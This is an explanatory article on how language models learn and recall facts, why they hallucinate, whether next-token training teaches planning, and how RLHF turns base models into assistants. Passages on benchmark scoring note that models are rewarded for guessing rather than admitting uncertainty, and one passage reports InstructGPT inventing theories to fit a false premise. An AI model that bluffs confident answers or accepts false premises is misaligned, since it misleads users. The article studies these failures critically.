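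### Facts that a model can recite but not use

Researchers can't easily find every passage in a real corpus that states a given fact, so they can't use real corpora to test cleanly how wording affects recall. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, therefore invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of all of them, fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of them, and then asked the models about the other half.

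Models trained on one biography per person learned to reproduce the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7 percent of the questions correctly. Most correct answers were birth dates, which always came straight after the name. A larger model and 1,350 passes through the data did not solve the problem. Accuracy rose to 96.6 percent with five biographies per person that varied in wording and sentence order. It was 41 percent when the wording varied but the sentence order was fixed.

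Probes of the network's activations also showed the difference. After training on one biography per person, a probe applied early in the text identified the employer only about 2 percent of the time, close to guessing, and succeeded only just before the employer's name. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from all the preceding text, including the birth date and university, rather than from the person's name alone. After varied training, the probe could identify all six attributes almost perfectly before the biography had mentioned any of them.

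Not every fact needs several wordings, since the model also answered better about people with only one biography when other people had varied ones. Mixing questions and answers about half the people into pretraining raised accuracy for the other half to 86.6 percent, even when each person had only one biography. BERT-type models, which predict hidden words from the text on both sides, mostly failed to answer the questions even after varied training, so predicting from both sides doesn't guarantee that a model can use what it has stored.

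Small models trained on invented people may differ from commercial ones, but *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), which adapts the same data, cites evidence that both kinds store and use facts in a similar way. Calderon and colleagues found that a question's wording had no significant effect on recall in any of their 13 models. This is consistent with the biography results, since large corpora describe many facts in different ways.

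### Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts

Developers often want to add facts after pretraining. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects the facts a model already has. A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a model. The researchers asked PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, simple questions such as "Who founded Science of Mind?" They collected 170 answers to each question using different example prompts, and classified the fact as unknown if none of the answers was correct.

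They then fine-tuned the model on sets with different shares of unknown facts. It learned the unknown ones much more slowly. After 5 to 10 passes through the data, when performance on separate questions was highest, it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and the unknown ones had done almost no harm. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and it gave more false answers to other questions. A simple formula describes the effect on test accuracy, in percent:

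accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 · k − 8.3 · u

Here k and u are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a fraction of the whole set. If half the set is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. In the experiment with such a set, accuracy fell from 43.0 percent at its best point to 38.8 percent at the end of training.

The model also got worse at recalling facts it had known well. When it was fine-tuned only on facts it didn't know, its accuracy on questions it had always answered correctly before fine-tuning fell from 95.6 percent at the best point in the run to 55.8 percent at the end. Accuracy fell even on kinds of questions that were not in the fine-tuning set, so learning where an unfamiliar place is can make a model worse at naming a company's founder.

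Gekhman and colleagues suggest that the model learns to give answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support. There may also be a more specific cause. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

Fine-tuning on facts that the model had answered correctly only some of the time gave 43.6 percent accuracy, compared with 40.5 percent for facts it had always answered correctly. This supports the view that fine-tuning mainly improves access to existing knowledge, though the experiment covered only one model and short answers.

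The team also replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". At the best point in training, the model answered 58.7 percent of the test questions and got 61.8 percent of those right. About 36 percent of all its replies were therefore correct and 22 percent false, compared with 43 and 57 percent for the model trained on the original answers. The new labels reduced false answers by about 35 percentage points and correct answers by about 7.

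### Facts seen once and the expected rate of error

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that base models would make false statements even if every sentence in the corpus were true. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered "03-07", 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

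Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. Suppose a corpus contains ten statements of birthdays, five about Einstein, three about Marie Curie and one each about two other people. Two of the ten statements, or 20 percent, are about someone whose birthday occurs only once. Alan Turing devised an estimator that takes this share as an estimate of the probability that the next such statement will be about someone whose birthday isn't in the corpus. If the model has to give a date for such a person, it will nearly always be wrong. This argument applies even if the model remembers the birthdays it has seen only once.

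Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact occurs once, m is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for birthdays), N is the number of training examples and δ measures miscalibration. If s is 20 percent, δ is zero and N is 100 million, the two middle terms are 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so the model must give a false answer at least 18.0 percent of the time. With one million examples the bound is only 7.7 percent, and with 10,000 it is below zero, so it rules out no error rate. The team also proves that a perfectly calibrated model can keep its error rate to about 20.1 percent with 100 million examples, so the bound in that case is nearly as high as it could be.

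Calibration means that the model's probabilities match real frequencies. To measure miscalibration, δ takes the answers to which the model gives a probability above 1/m and is the difference between their total share of the model's output and their share of the training distribution. If these shares are 90 and 80 percent, δ is 0.1. In that case, scaling down the probabilities of those answers would lower the pretraining loss, so training tends to bring δ close to zero. A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no false statements, but if the training text always gives a date, the model's δ is 1 and the bound becomes trivial.

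A program can avoid such errors by answering from a fixed table and replying "I don't know" to everything else. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that every language model must hallucinate. Their bound applies to models fitted closely to the distribution of text. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, describe how good calibration on rare facts can require a model to give probability to statements that are absent from the data and may be false.

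The bound covers only arbitrary facts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) contrasts these with systematic facts, which follow from rules. A model that can subtract may correctly answer 226 − 68 without having seen that problem.

It is also only a lower bound, and models make other errors. In Calderon and colleagues' test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts without a chain of thought, so missing data can't explain those failures. With a chain of thought, reasoning models recalled 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts they could not recall directly, but at most 20 percent of those they had not encoded.

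### Scoring rules that reward guessing

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" more often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that common tests discourage it. Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting uncertainty. If a correct answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, a guess with a 10 percent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" scores 0.

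They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being correct then has the expected score

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 90 percent, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 80 percent sure would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1, and should say that it doesn't know.

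A benchmark's scoring rule can affect which models developers release, one of the levels of influence that *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) separates. Developers who choose the version with the highest score may favour one that guesses. The scoring rule doesn't directly change a model's weights, but the reward in reinforcement learning does. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning. Moderate rewards significantly reduced the number of wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

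## Whether predicting one token at a time teaches a model to look ahead

The order of a text also matters when an early word depends on a later one. To end the second line of a couplet with "rabbit", a writer has to choose earlier words that lead up to it, but a language model produces the first word of that line before the last. Critics therefore often argue that next-token predictors can't plan.

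Models do produce their output one token at a time, but the argument is wrong that training rewards each computation only for its effect on the next token.

Producing tokens one at a time doesn't limit which texts a model can write. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of any text is a product of next-token probabilities:

P(x₁, x₂, x₃) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂)

A model that gave every token the correct probability, given the tokens before it, would write couplets as well planned as those in its training data, because the correct probability of a line's first word already reflects how lines that begin with that word continue.

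Real models make errors, and these can accumulate. If each token has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a 200-token text has an 87 percent chance of containing at least one error. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, point out that such errors are a failure to carry out a plan. The model may still have learned to predict each token well, and a program that checks the output and backtracks could then correct the errors. Bachmann and Nagarajan asked whether next-token training always produces an accurate predictor in the first place.

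### How later tokens affect earlier computations

The pretraining loss combines the losses at all positions. Write L_i for the loss at position i, where the model predicts token i + 1, and r_i for the activations at that position in some layer. Later positions can read r_i through attention, so the gradient of the summed loss has two parts:

∂L/∂r_i = ∂L_i/∂r_i + Σ_{j>i} ∂L_j/∂r_i

The losses on later tokens can change how the model processes earlier ones, even though a mask hides the later tokens from earlier predictions. Suppose a change to the weights raises the loss at position i by 0.1 but lowers it by 0.2 at each of three later positions. The total falls by 0.5, so training favours the change. Preparing for later tokens can therefore reduce the total loss, but only if the later predictions depend on that preparation.

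### A path with one hard choice

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a task in which they don't. In the path-star task, several paths lead outwards from a central start node. The prompt lists the connections in random order, then the start and the goal, which is the end of one path. The model has to write the path from start to goal. Here is a small graph with two paths:

4 → 7 → 2 → 8

4 → 1 → 6 → 5

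If the start is 4 and the goal is 8, the answer is 4, 7, 2, 8. A program can find it by working backwards, because only one connection leads into each node:

```
path = [goal]
while path[0] != start:
    path.insert(0, previous[path[0]])
```

During training, the model predicts each token from the correct earlier tokens, whatever it would have written itself. Researchers call this teacher forcing, and both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning normally work this way. In the example, it creates one hard prediction and two easy ones:

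| Token to predict | Correct answer so far | Simplest general method |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | Trace the path back from 8 to 2 and from 2 to 7 |
| 2 | 4, 7 | Find the connection that starts at 7 |
| 8 | 4, 7, 2 | Find the connection that starts at 2 |

The model quickly learns to look up the next connection. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to involuntary cues from its trainer. Once the lookup works, the losses and gradients for the later tokens are close to zero. Only the loss on the first choice still depends on whether the model can trace the path backwards.

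That loss gives very little guidance, because a mistake at any step of the backward search makes the answer no better than a guess. If there were ten candidate operations for each of four steps, only one of the 10,000 combinations would be right, and a model that got three steps right would have no lower loss than a model that got none right.

The researchers trained models on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. These are the percentages of correct paths for GPT-2 Large, an already pretrained model, on paths of five nodes:

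| Branches | Chance | Teacher forcing | Answer written backwards | Trained without the correct earlier tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 | 20 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 | 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0 |

The model trained with teacher forcing guessed the first node and then followed the path from there. When given a random first node on graphs with up to ten branches, it followed the path from that node almost every time, even if it led away from the goal. A network without attention failed in the same way, so the transformer architecture is not the cause.

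GPT-2 Large also did no better than chance when trained to predict only the first choice, so the lookup removes the help that the later tokens could have given rather than making that choice harder to learn.

### Changes that make the task learnable

Writing the answer backwards turns every prediction, including the first, into a lookup. The last column of the table shows a different remedy, teacherless training. It replaces the correct earlier tokens with dummy tokens, so the model has to predict the whole path from the prompt. The easiest node to predict is then the one before the goal, and from there the model can work back towards the start. GPT-2 Large did learn the later nodes first. But teacherless training failed on paths of 20 nodes, and small models trained from scratch succeeded only on the simplest graph.

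Other changes to the training target also work:

- *The Factorization Curse* (2024) reports reliable success with an objective that has the model predict tokens from many different parts of the sequence, not just from those before them.
- *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) added a target for the order in which tokens will appear. This was the only method in its comparison to solve graphs with five branches of length five perfectly.
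- *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) trained small transformers to predict two tokens ahead and found that they learned to reason backwards from the goal.

In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, several methods that also train models to predict later tokens made them consistently worse at predicting the next one.

Models can sometimes learn to look ahead without a change of target. *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) kept teacher forcing but inserted a later node from the path into the training text as a subgoal, which helped models solve longer paths. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, hid or replaced some of the correct earlier tokens. If 7 is hidden in the example, the model can predict 2 by finding the node before 8. Finding that node is also the first step towards predicting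 7, so the hard task breaks down into smaller ones.

Frydenlund also found that models could learn the task with ordinary teacher forcing if the prompt listed each path's connections in order, mixed with those of the other paths. Frydenlund concludes that the broader claim about next-token prediction is "unfounded, or at least extremely limited", although the task still became harder as the graphs grew. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) reports that next-token training also succeeds when the model has memorised the graph in its weights instead of having to read it from the prompt.

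The failure is therefore real but depends on details of the task. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that it also affects stories. A novel may present a conflict, then a backstory, then a resolution that the author planned first. A model that has read the backstory can predict the resolution easily, so it may never learn how the resolution should shape the conflict. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether their result extends to ordinary text. The node numbers in their task are random, so only tracing the whole path helps with the first choice, but early events in a story usually offer many weaker clues to what follows.

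### Tasks with many correct answers

In *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a milder form of the problem in tasks loosely modelled on creative work. One of their examples is the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to start from "sneakers", which connects shoes with spies, even though the word comes last.

In the simplest task, a model sees sets of two children followed by their shared parent and has to produce new sets. The efficient method is to choose a parent first and then two of its children. But with teacher forcing, the model sees both children before it predicts the parent, so it can identify the parent from them. It then learns to predict the second child from the first, without using the parent. With 10 parents who have 20 children each, that means there are 3,800 ordered pairs of siblings to learn, compared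 with 200 links between parents and children.

The researchers measured the share of outputs that were valid, distinct and absent from the training data. When they added teacherless training to the fine-tuning of Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, this share rose almost fivefold on two of the four tasks. Copying from the training data also fell greatly. With a much smaller transformer, the gains were small or absent. Standard training needed more data on these tasks but did not fail completely. When larger models summarized news, teacherless training made their output only slightly more varied.

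### Rhymes chosen before the line begins

Some models do look ahead. Lindsey and colleagues examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line that ended in "a starving rabbit". The researchers found components for "rabbit" and "habit" already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. They had expected it to improvise and choose a rhyme only at the end.

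They then suppressed these components and activated one for "green", which changed the predicted last word only when they intervened at the line break. The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" components promoted "like", which sets up the comparison, and suppressing them produced a transition that suited "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, Claude ended its line with the injected word 70 percent of the time. For example, a line about a "peaceful night" became "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

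This is strong evidence of planning in these cases, but the researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Either Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't always plan or their method missed some of its plans. The model had also gone through post-training, so the result doesn't show that next-token pretraining alone produced this ability.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, looked for similar mechanisms in Qwen3 models. They say a model is planning only if an internal representation causes it to write a particular later word and also to write words that prepare for it. Reading a future word from the activations is not enough, because a probe could probably also predict the future output of a model that only writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which takes no planning.

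In one test, models had to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", which requires choosing between "a" and "an" before writing "accountant". The 14-billion-weight model chose "an" in over 80 percent of the cases that required it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Switching off the components for the planned word made "an" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely.

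The results for couplets were weaker. When Hanna and Ameisen changed the rhyme sound represented at the end of the first line, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for rhymes without intervention. But the models did little to choose earlier words in the second line that led up to the new rhyme.

Whether a model looks ahead seems to depend on both its size and its family. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) probed models at the line break for information about the coming rhyme. The signal grew steadily with size in the Gemma 3 models, but in the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families it was clear only in the largest model of each.

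Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing may be one reason planning appears so late. If a model fails to predict "an" during training, it still receives "an" from the text, which makes "accountant" easier to predict.

### Three ways to learn something the next token doesn't need

A model can also prepare for later predictions without choosing a particular word in advance. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, studied why models represent information that doesn't help with the immediate next token. For any position, they divide the gradient for the weights into three parts:

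∇L = ∇L(direct) + ∇L(precached) + ∇L(shared)

Direct learning comes from how the activations at a position affect the prediction of the next token. Precaching comes from how those activations affect, through attention, the predictions of later tokens. Circuit sharing occurs because the same weights process every position. When training develops a computation because it is useful at one position, the network also runs it at positions where it has no immediate use.

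The researchers tested precaching by blocking the gradients from later losses to earlier activations. In one artificial task, a model read random tokens and then had to output those that had most often followed "A". While the model was reading, knowing that the previous token was "A" didn't help it predict the next token, which was random. Models trained with these gradients blocked never learned the task.

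They also trained a model on Othello and measured how much each route contributed to its representation of the board. These are the 95 percent confidence intervals, in which higher values mean a larger contribution:

| Route | Squares that affect the next legal moves | Squares that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Direct learning | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Precaching | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
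| Circuit sharing | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |

Precaching and circuit sharing explain why the model represents even squares that are irrelevant to the next move. It represents these squares less accurately because they lack direct learning, which also explains why Othello models tend to confuse boards with the same legal moves.

On simple children's stories, small models trained without precaching had a loss of 3.29, compared with 2.53 for ordinary models, so they typically assigned the correct token a probability of 3.7 percent instead of 8.0 percent. Yet probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from both kinds of model, so simple grammar came mainly from direct learning. Precaching contributed more to how the models represented a passage's position in the story.

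Retraining a large model to trace these routes would take too much compute, so for Gemma 2 2B the team switched off components and compared the effects on the next token and on later ones. Components with an unusually large effect on one relative to the other were often related to code and other formal text.

*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) introduced the term "precaching" and contrasts it with "breadcrumbs", information that a model computes for the current token and that happens to be useful later too. It found little precaching in models the size of GPT-2 and more in larger ones. Precaching is also distinct from predicting future words. Rofin and colleagues found that the components of Gemma 2 with the strongest signs of precaching contributed less than others to predicting words a few tokens ahead. They take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The result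 describes a general tendency over short distances, so it does not rule out planning in special cases such as rhymes.

### What a model can learn when the text includes the steps

Teacher forcing fails on the path-star task because the first choice requires a backward search that the answer leaves out. The same training method can learn much more when the text includes the intermediate steps. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) proves that for any function a computer can compute efficiently, there is a dataset with such steps from which a next-token predictor can efficiently learn a close approximation.

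This holds even for a linear predictor, which only compares weighted sums of the earlier tokens. It can't determine in one step whether exactly one of two bits, a and b, is 1. But it can if it first writes an intermediate bit c, which is 1 when a + b is at least 2. The answer is then 1 when a + b − 2c is at least 1. Subtracting 2c reduces the sum to 0 when both bits are 1 and leaves it unchanged otherwise.

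Any efficient computation can be broken into a manageable number of such steps. Teacher forcing helps here because it gives the model the correct result of each step, so the next step is a separate, easy problem. Malach trained a simple network without attention on multiplications with all the steps written out. It solved 96.9 percent of new four-digit by four-digit problems, compared with 5.3 percent for GPT-4 in an earlier study.

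The theorem guarantees that a suitable dataset exists, but the proof creates it by recording the steps of a machine that already computes the function. The proof doesn't show that ordinary text contains such steps. Worked solutions in textbooks include many of them, but a published poem doesn't list the rhymes the poet rejected. Malach acknowledges that data with long sequences of steps may be expensive or impossible to obtain.

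Bachmann and Nagarajan see no contradiction with their own result. On the path-star graph, the missing steps are the path in reverse, and a model that writes these steps first no longer faces a hard choice. The equivalent for a story is less clear.

In reinforcement learning, the model also continues from its own tokens. If it chooses the wrong first node, no training text corrects the mistake, and the whole answer gets a low score. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this may put more pressure on models to plan, though they did not test it.

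## How a text predictor becomes an assistant

A base model continues whatever text it receives, even if that text is a request. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) includes an example with the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3, OpenAI's base model from 2020, continued with "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old" and then similar requests about relativity, the big bang and evolution. InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, answered that people went to the moon, took pictures and "sent them back to the earth so we could all see them."

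GPT-3's continuation is reasonable as a prediction. On a web page, a request like this may well belong to a list of exercises, in which case the next line is probably another exercise. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 was predicting how the text would continue if it came from a random web page.

The base model may still be able to do what the request asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give the example of a question about the purpose of a list in some code. GPT-3 continued the question with four multiple-choice options, as if it came from an exam, but answered it in about half of all attempts.

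### Demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement learning

Ouyang and colleagues turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote good replies to prompts, some of which came from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors themselves. The team fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts and their replies, using the ordinary next-token loss. After one pass through the data, the loss on unseen replies rose, but people preferred the models that had trained for longer. The loss depends on the probability of the exact words a contractor chose, whereas raters judge only the reply the model writes.

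In the second step, the fine-tuned model wrote between four and nine replies to each prompt and the contractors ranked them. A ranking of nine replies gives 36 pairs. The team used rankings for about 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, which gives each reply y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). For each pair of a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, the loss is

−log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

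If the preferred reply scores 2 points higher, the reward model gives an 88 percent probability that a rater would prefer it, and the loss is 0.13. In one test, reward models correctly predicted 72.4 percent of the choices made by raters whose judgments they were trained on and 69.6 percent of those made by other raters. The raters agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time, so there was little room for better predictions.

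The third step is reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts. The model writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and training raises the value of

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the model from the first step, z is a text from the pretraining corpus, and β and γ are constants. Averaged over the model's replies, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between π and π₀, so the β term is called a KL penalty. If β is 0.1 and π is ten times as likely as π₀ to give some reply, the penalty for that reply is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23 points. The reward model learned from replies similar to those of π₀, so its scores are less reliable for very different texts. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards bad replies that score well.

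The penalty also changes the optimum, which no longer puts all the probability on the highest-scoring reply. Leaving out the last term, the best possible model is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β )

Suppose π₀ gives one reply a probability of 90 percent and another 10 percent, and the second reply scores 1 point higher. The second reply's probability then rises to 45 percent when β is 0.5 and to 94 percent when β is 0.2. This kind of reinforcement learning reweights the earlier model's replies, though a small β can make a rare reply the usual one.

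Direct preference optimization (DPO) comes from the same equation. Solving that equation for the score gives β log[π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)] plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The reward model's loss contains only the difference between two scores, so the constant cancels, leaving the DPO loss. Developers can therefore train on the pairs directly.

Ouyang and colleagues added the last term of the objective, ordinary pretraining, because reinforcement learning had lowered the model's scores on reading comprehension and translation. Mixing in pretraining text recovered much of the loss, although the model still scored below GPT-3 on some of these tests. Raising β instead did not fully restore the scores, and it greatly lowered the replies' scores on the reward model.

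### What the training changed in 2022

Raters preferred replies from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. A little training on people's preferences had improved the model's usefulness as an assistant more than making it over 100 times larger, though this doesn't mean that the smaller model knew more. When both models had 175 billion weights, raters preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time, or 71 percent when GPT-3 received a prompt with examples of how to follow instructions.

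The two kinds of fine-tuning had different effects. OpenAI published these figures, in percent, averaged over models of several sizes:

| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised fine-tuning only | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions | 22 | 21 | 41 |
| Replies with invented information, when the task supplied the facts | 41 | 8 | 17 |

Supervised fine-tuning did not improve the score on the first measure, but reinforcement learning doubled it. On the second measure, models with only supervised fine-tuning did best, and models that also had reinforcement learning invented information about twice as often.

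Some effects reached well beyond the training examples. Over 96 percent of those examples were in English, yet InstructGPT could write a story in French about a time-travelling frog when given a French prompt. GPT-3 had continued the same prompt with more story ideas. Ouyang and colleagues chose such prompts as illustrations and did not measure how often this worked. They note that InstructGPT sometimes replied in English.

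Training on human preferences could also produce habits nobody intended. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspect that it hedged so much because they had told contractors to reward replies that admit uncertainty. InstructGPT also accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. The researchers suspect that too few of its training prompts contained false premises.

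The two fine-tuning runs for the largest model took about 1.8 percent as much computation as pretraining GPT-3. OpenAI suggested at the time that such training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since so little training could teach only a limited amount. But the small amount of computation is weak evidence for this, because it doesn't show what the model computed before and after fine-tuning.

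### The superficial alignment hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training teaches it which of the many formats in its corpus to use with users.

A simple formula makes the idea more concrete. Let k be the kind of text to which a prompt belongs, such as a list of exercises or a question with an answer. Then

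P(answer | prompt) = Σ_k P(k | prompt) · P(answer | k, prompt)

Suppose a base model is given a question and assigns a 70 percent probability to the text being a list of exercises and a 30 percent probability to it being a question followed by an answer. A correct answer comes next 5 percent of the time in the first case and 90 percent of the time in the second, so the model answers correctly 30.5 percent of the time overall. If fine-tuning raises the probability of the second case to 99 percent and changes nothing else, the model answers correctly 89 percent of the time. In this example, the model answers far more questions correctly even though its ability to answer, represented by the 90 percent, has stayed the same.

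To test the hypothesis, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 examples. They took most of these from forums and how-to articles, wrote 200 themselves, and gave all the replies a similar style. In a comparison on 300 prompts, people judged the model's reply at least as good as GPT-4's in 43 percent of cases, and they tended to prefer its replies to those of the same Llama model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In tests with a smaller model, using up to 16 times as many examples did not raise ChatGPT's ratings of the model's replies, but using examples with more varied prompts and better replies did.

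Each of the 1,000 training examples had a single question and a single reply. In live conversations, the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. Adding 30 example conversations to the training data reduced this to 1 of 46. The model probably learned to use information from earlier turns during pretraining, since 30 conversations seem too few to teach it.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tests a way to make a base model answer like an assistant without changing its weights. The method, URIAL, puts a 1,011-token prompt before the user's question, containing a description of a helpful assistant and three example questions with carefully styled answers. OpenAI's models graded the replies from 1 to 5. The base model Mistral-7B averaged 4.63 with this prompt, compared with 4.44 for the version its developers had fine-tuned. The base Llama 2 70B also scored slightly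 higher with the prompt than its fine-tuned version, while the weaker Llama 2 7B scored slightly lower.

Lin and colleagues also compared the models token by token. They had the fine-tuned Llama 2 7B write replies, then gave the base model the reply so far at each token and checked how it ranked the possible next tokens. The base model's top-ranked token matched the fine-tuned model's choice 77.7 percent of the time, and that choice was among the base model's top three 92.2 percent of the time. The largest differences were near the start of a reply and often involved words such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry".

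This high agreement is limited evidence, because the base model always continued from the fine-tuned model's words. In the path-star task, models that were similarly given the correct preceding tokens predicted everything except the one hard choice. In a 200-token reply, 92.2 percent agreement leaves about 16 tokens outside the base model's top three, and a few of them could determine the content of the rest. Lin and colleagues say that fine-tuning may still be necessary for mathematics, programming and agents.

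### Scores that rise with more examples

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found the clearest evidence against the hypothesis in mathematics. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and, separately, on 1,000 training problems from GSM8K, the test of grade-school mathematics. The first model solved 14.7 percent of new GSM8K problems and the second 46.5 percent. Yet GPT-4o, using LIMA's grading prompt, preferred the first model's answers 84.4 percent of the time and the second's 0.24 percent of the time. A judge that prefers a friendly wrong answer to a terse correct one can't show whether fine-tuning has improved a model's mathematics, and much of the evidence from LIMA and URIAL consists of such preferences. The judge was more reliable on multi-step factual questions, where it mostly preferred the more accurate model.

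The team then varied the number of examples for mathematics, programming, factual questions and following instructions. Performance P rose with the number of examples D roughly as a power law:

P ∝ D^(1/b)

If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply the score by 10^0.2, or about 1.6. The law can only hold over a limited range, because no score can exceed 100 percent. The largest training set had 15,000 examples.

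An analysis of the wrong answers found that format improved little after the first 100 examples, but errors in reasoning kept falling up to the full training set of several thousand. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is an over-simplification, though they leave open whether the models became better at reasoning or learned to apply an ability they already had. Either could explain the rising scores, since a base model that uses an ability on one problem in ten may need thousands of examples to learn to use it reliably.

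### Measuring the missing information

The dispute is partly about words, since "knowledge", "ability" and "format" have no agreed definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, by Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, replaces them with a quantity. A task T consists of a distribution of inputs and a rule for scoring outputs. Its complexity at a score δ is the length in bits of the shortest program P that reaches that score:

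C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

A second version allows the program to use a model's weights θ without counting them:

C(T, δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }

The difference between the two is the information the model contains about the task. Adding whole numbers has low complexity even without a model, because a two-line program can do it. Solving word problems about apples and oranges without a model presumably needs a very long program, which would have to handle English, plan the steps and calculate. The hypothesis is now that many useful tasks of this second kind need only a short program if that program can use a pretrained model.

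Such a program might look like this:

```
examples = decompress(code, model)
answer = model(examples + question)
```

Some programs put the examples at the start of a prompt and store them as a number, which arithmetic coding decodes using the model's predictions. If a 500-token prompt takes an average of 2 bits per token under the model, it adds only about 1,000 bits to the program. Other programs contain compressed training examples and fine-tune the model on them before it answers. A third group contains new weights for a small adapter, a set of extra matrices added to the network. The program's length doesn't include standard software libraries or the work of finding the program.

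The researchers tried many programs of all three kinds on SmolLM3 and two sizes of Olmo 3. Most experiments used the models as they were at the end of the first pretraining stage. For Olmo 3, this stage comes before mid-training, so these experiments test ordinary pretraining more fairly than most comparisons with base models do.

Without any adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6 and 29.6 percent of GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph of plain text) raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2 percent. A program of about 150 kilobytes reached 78.4 percent, and much longer ones hardly improved on this. In English-to-French translation, a 3,992-bit program raised Olmo3-7B from 22.6 to 34.4 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations.

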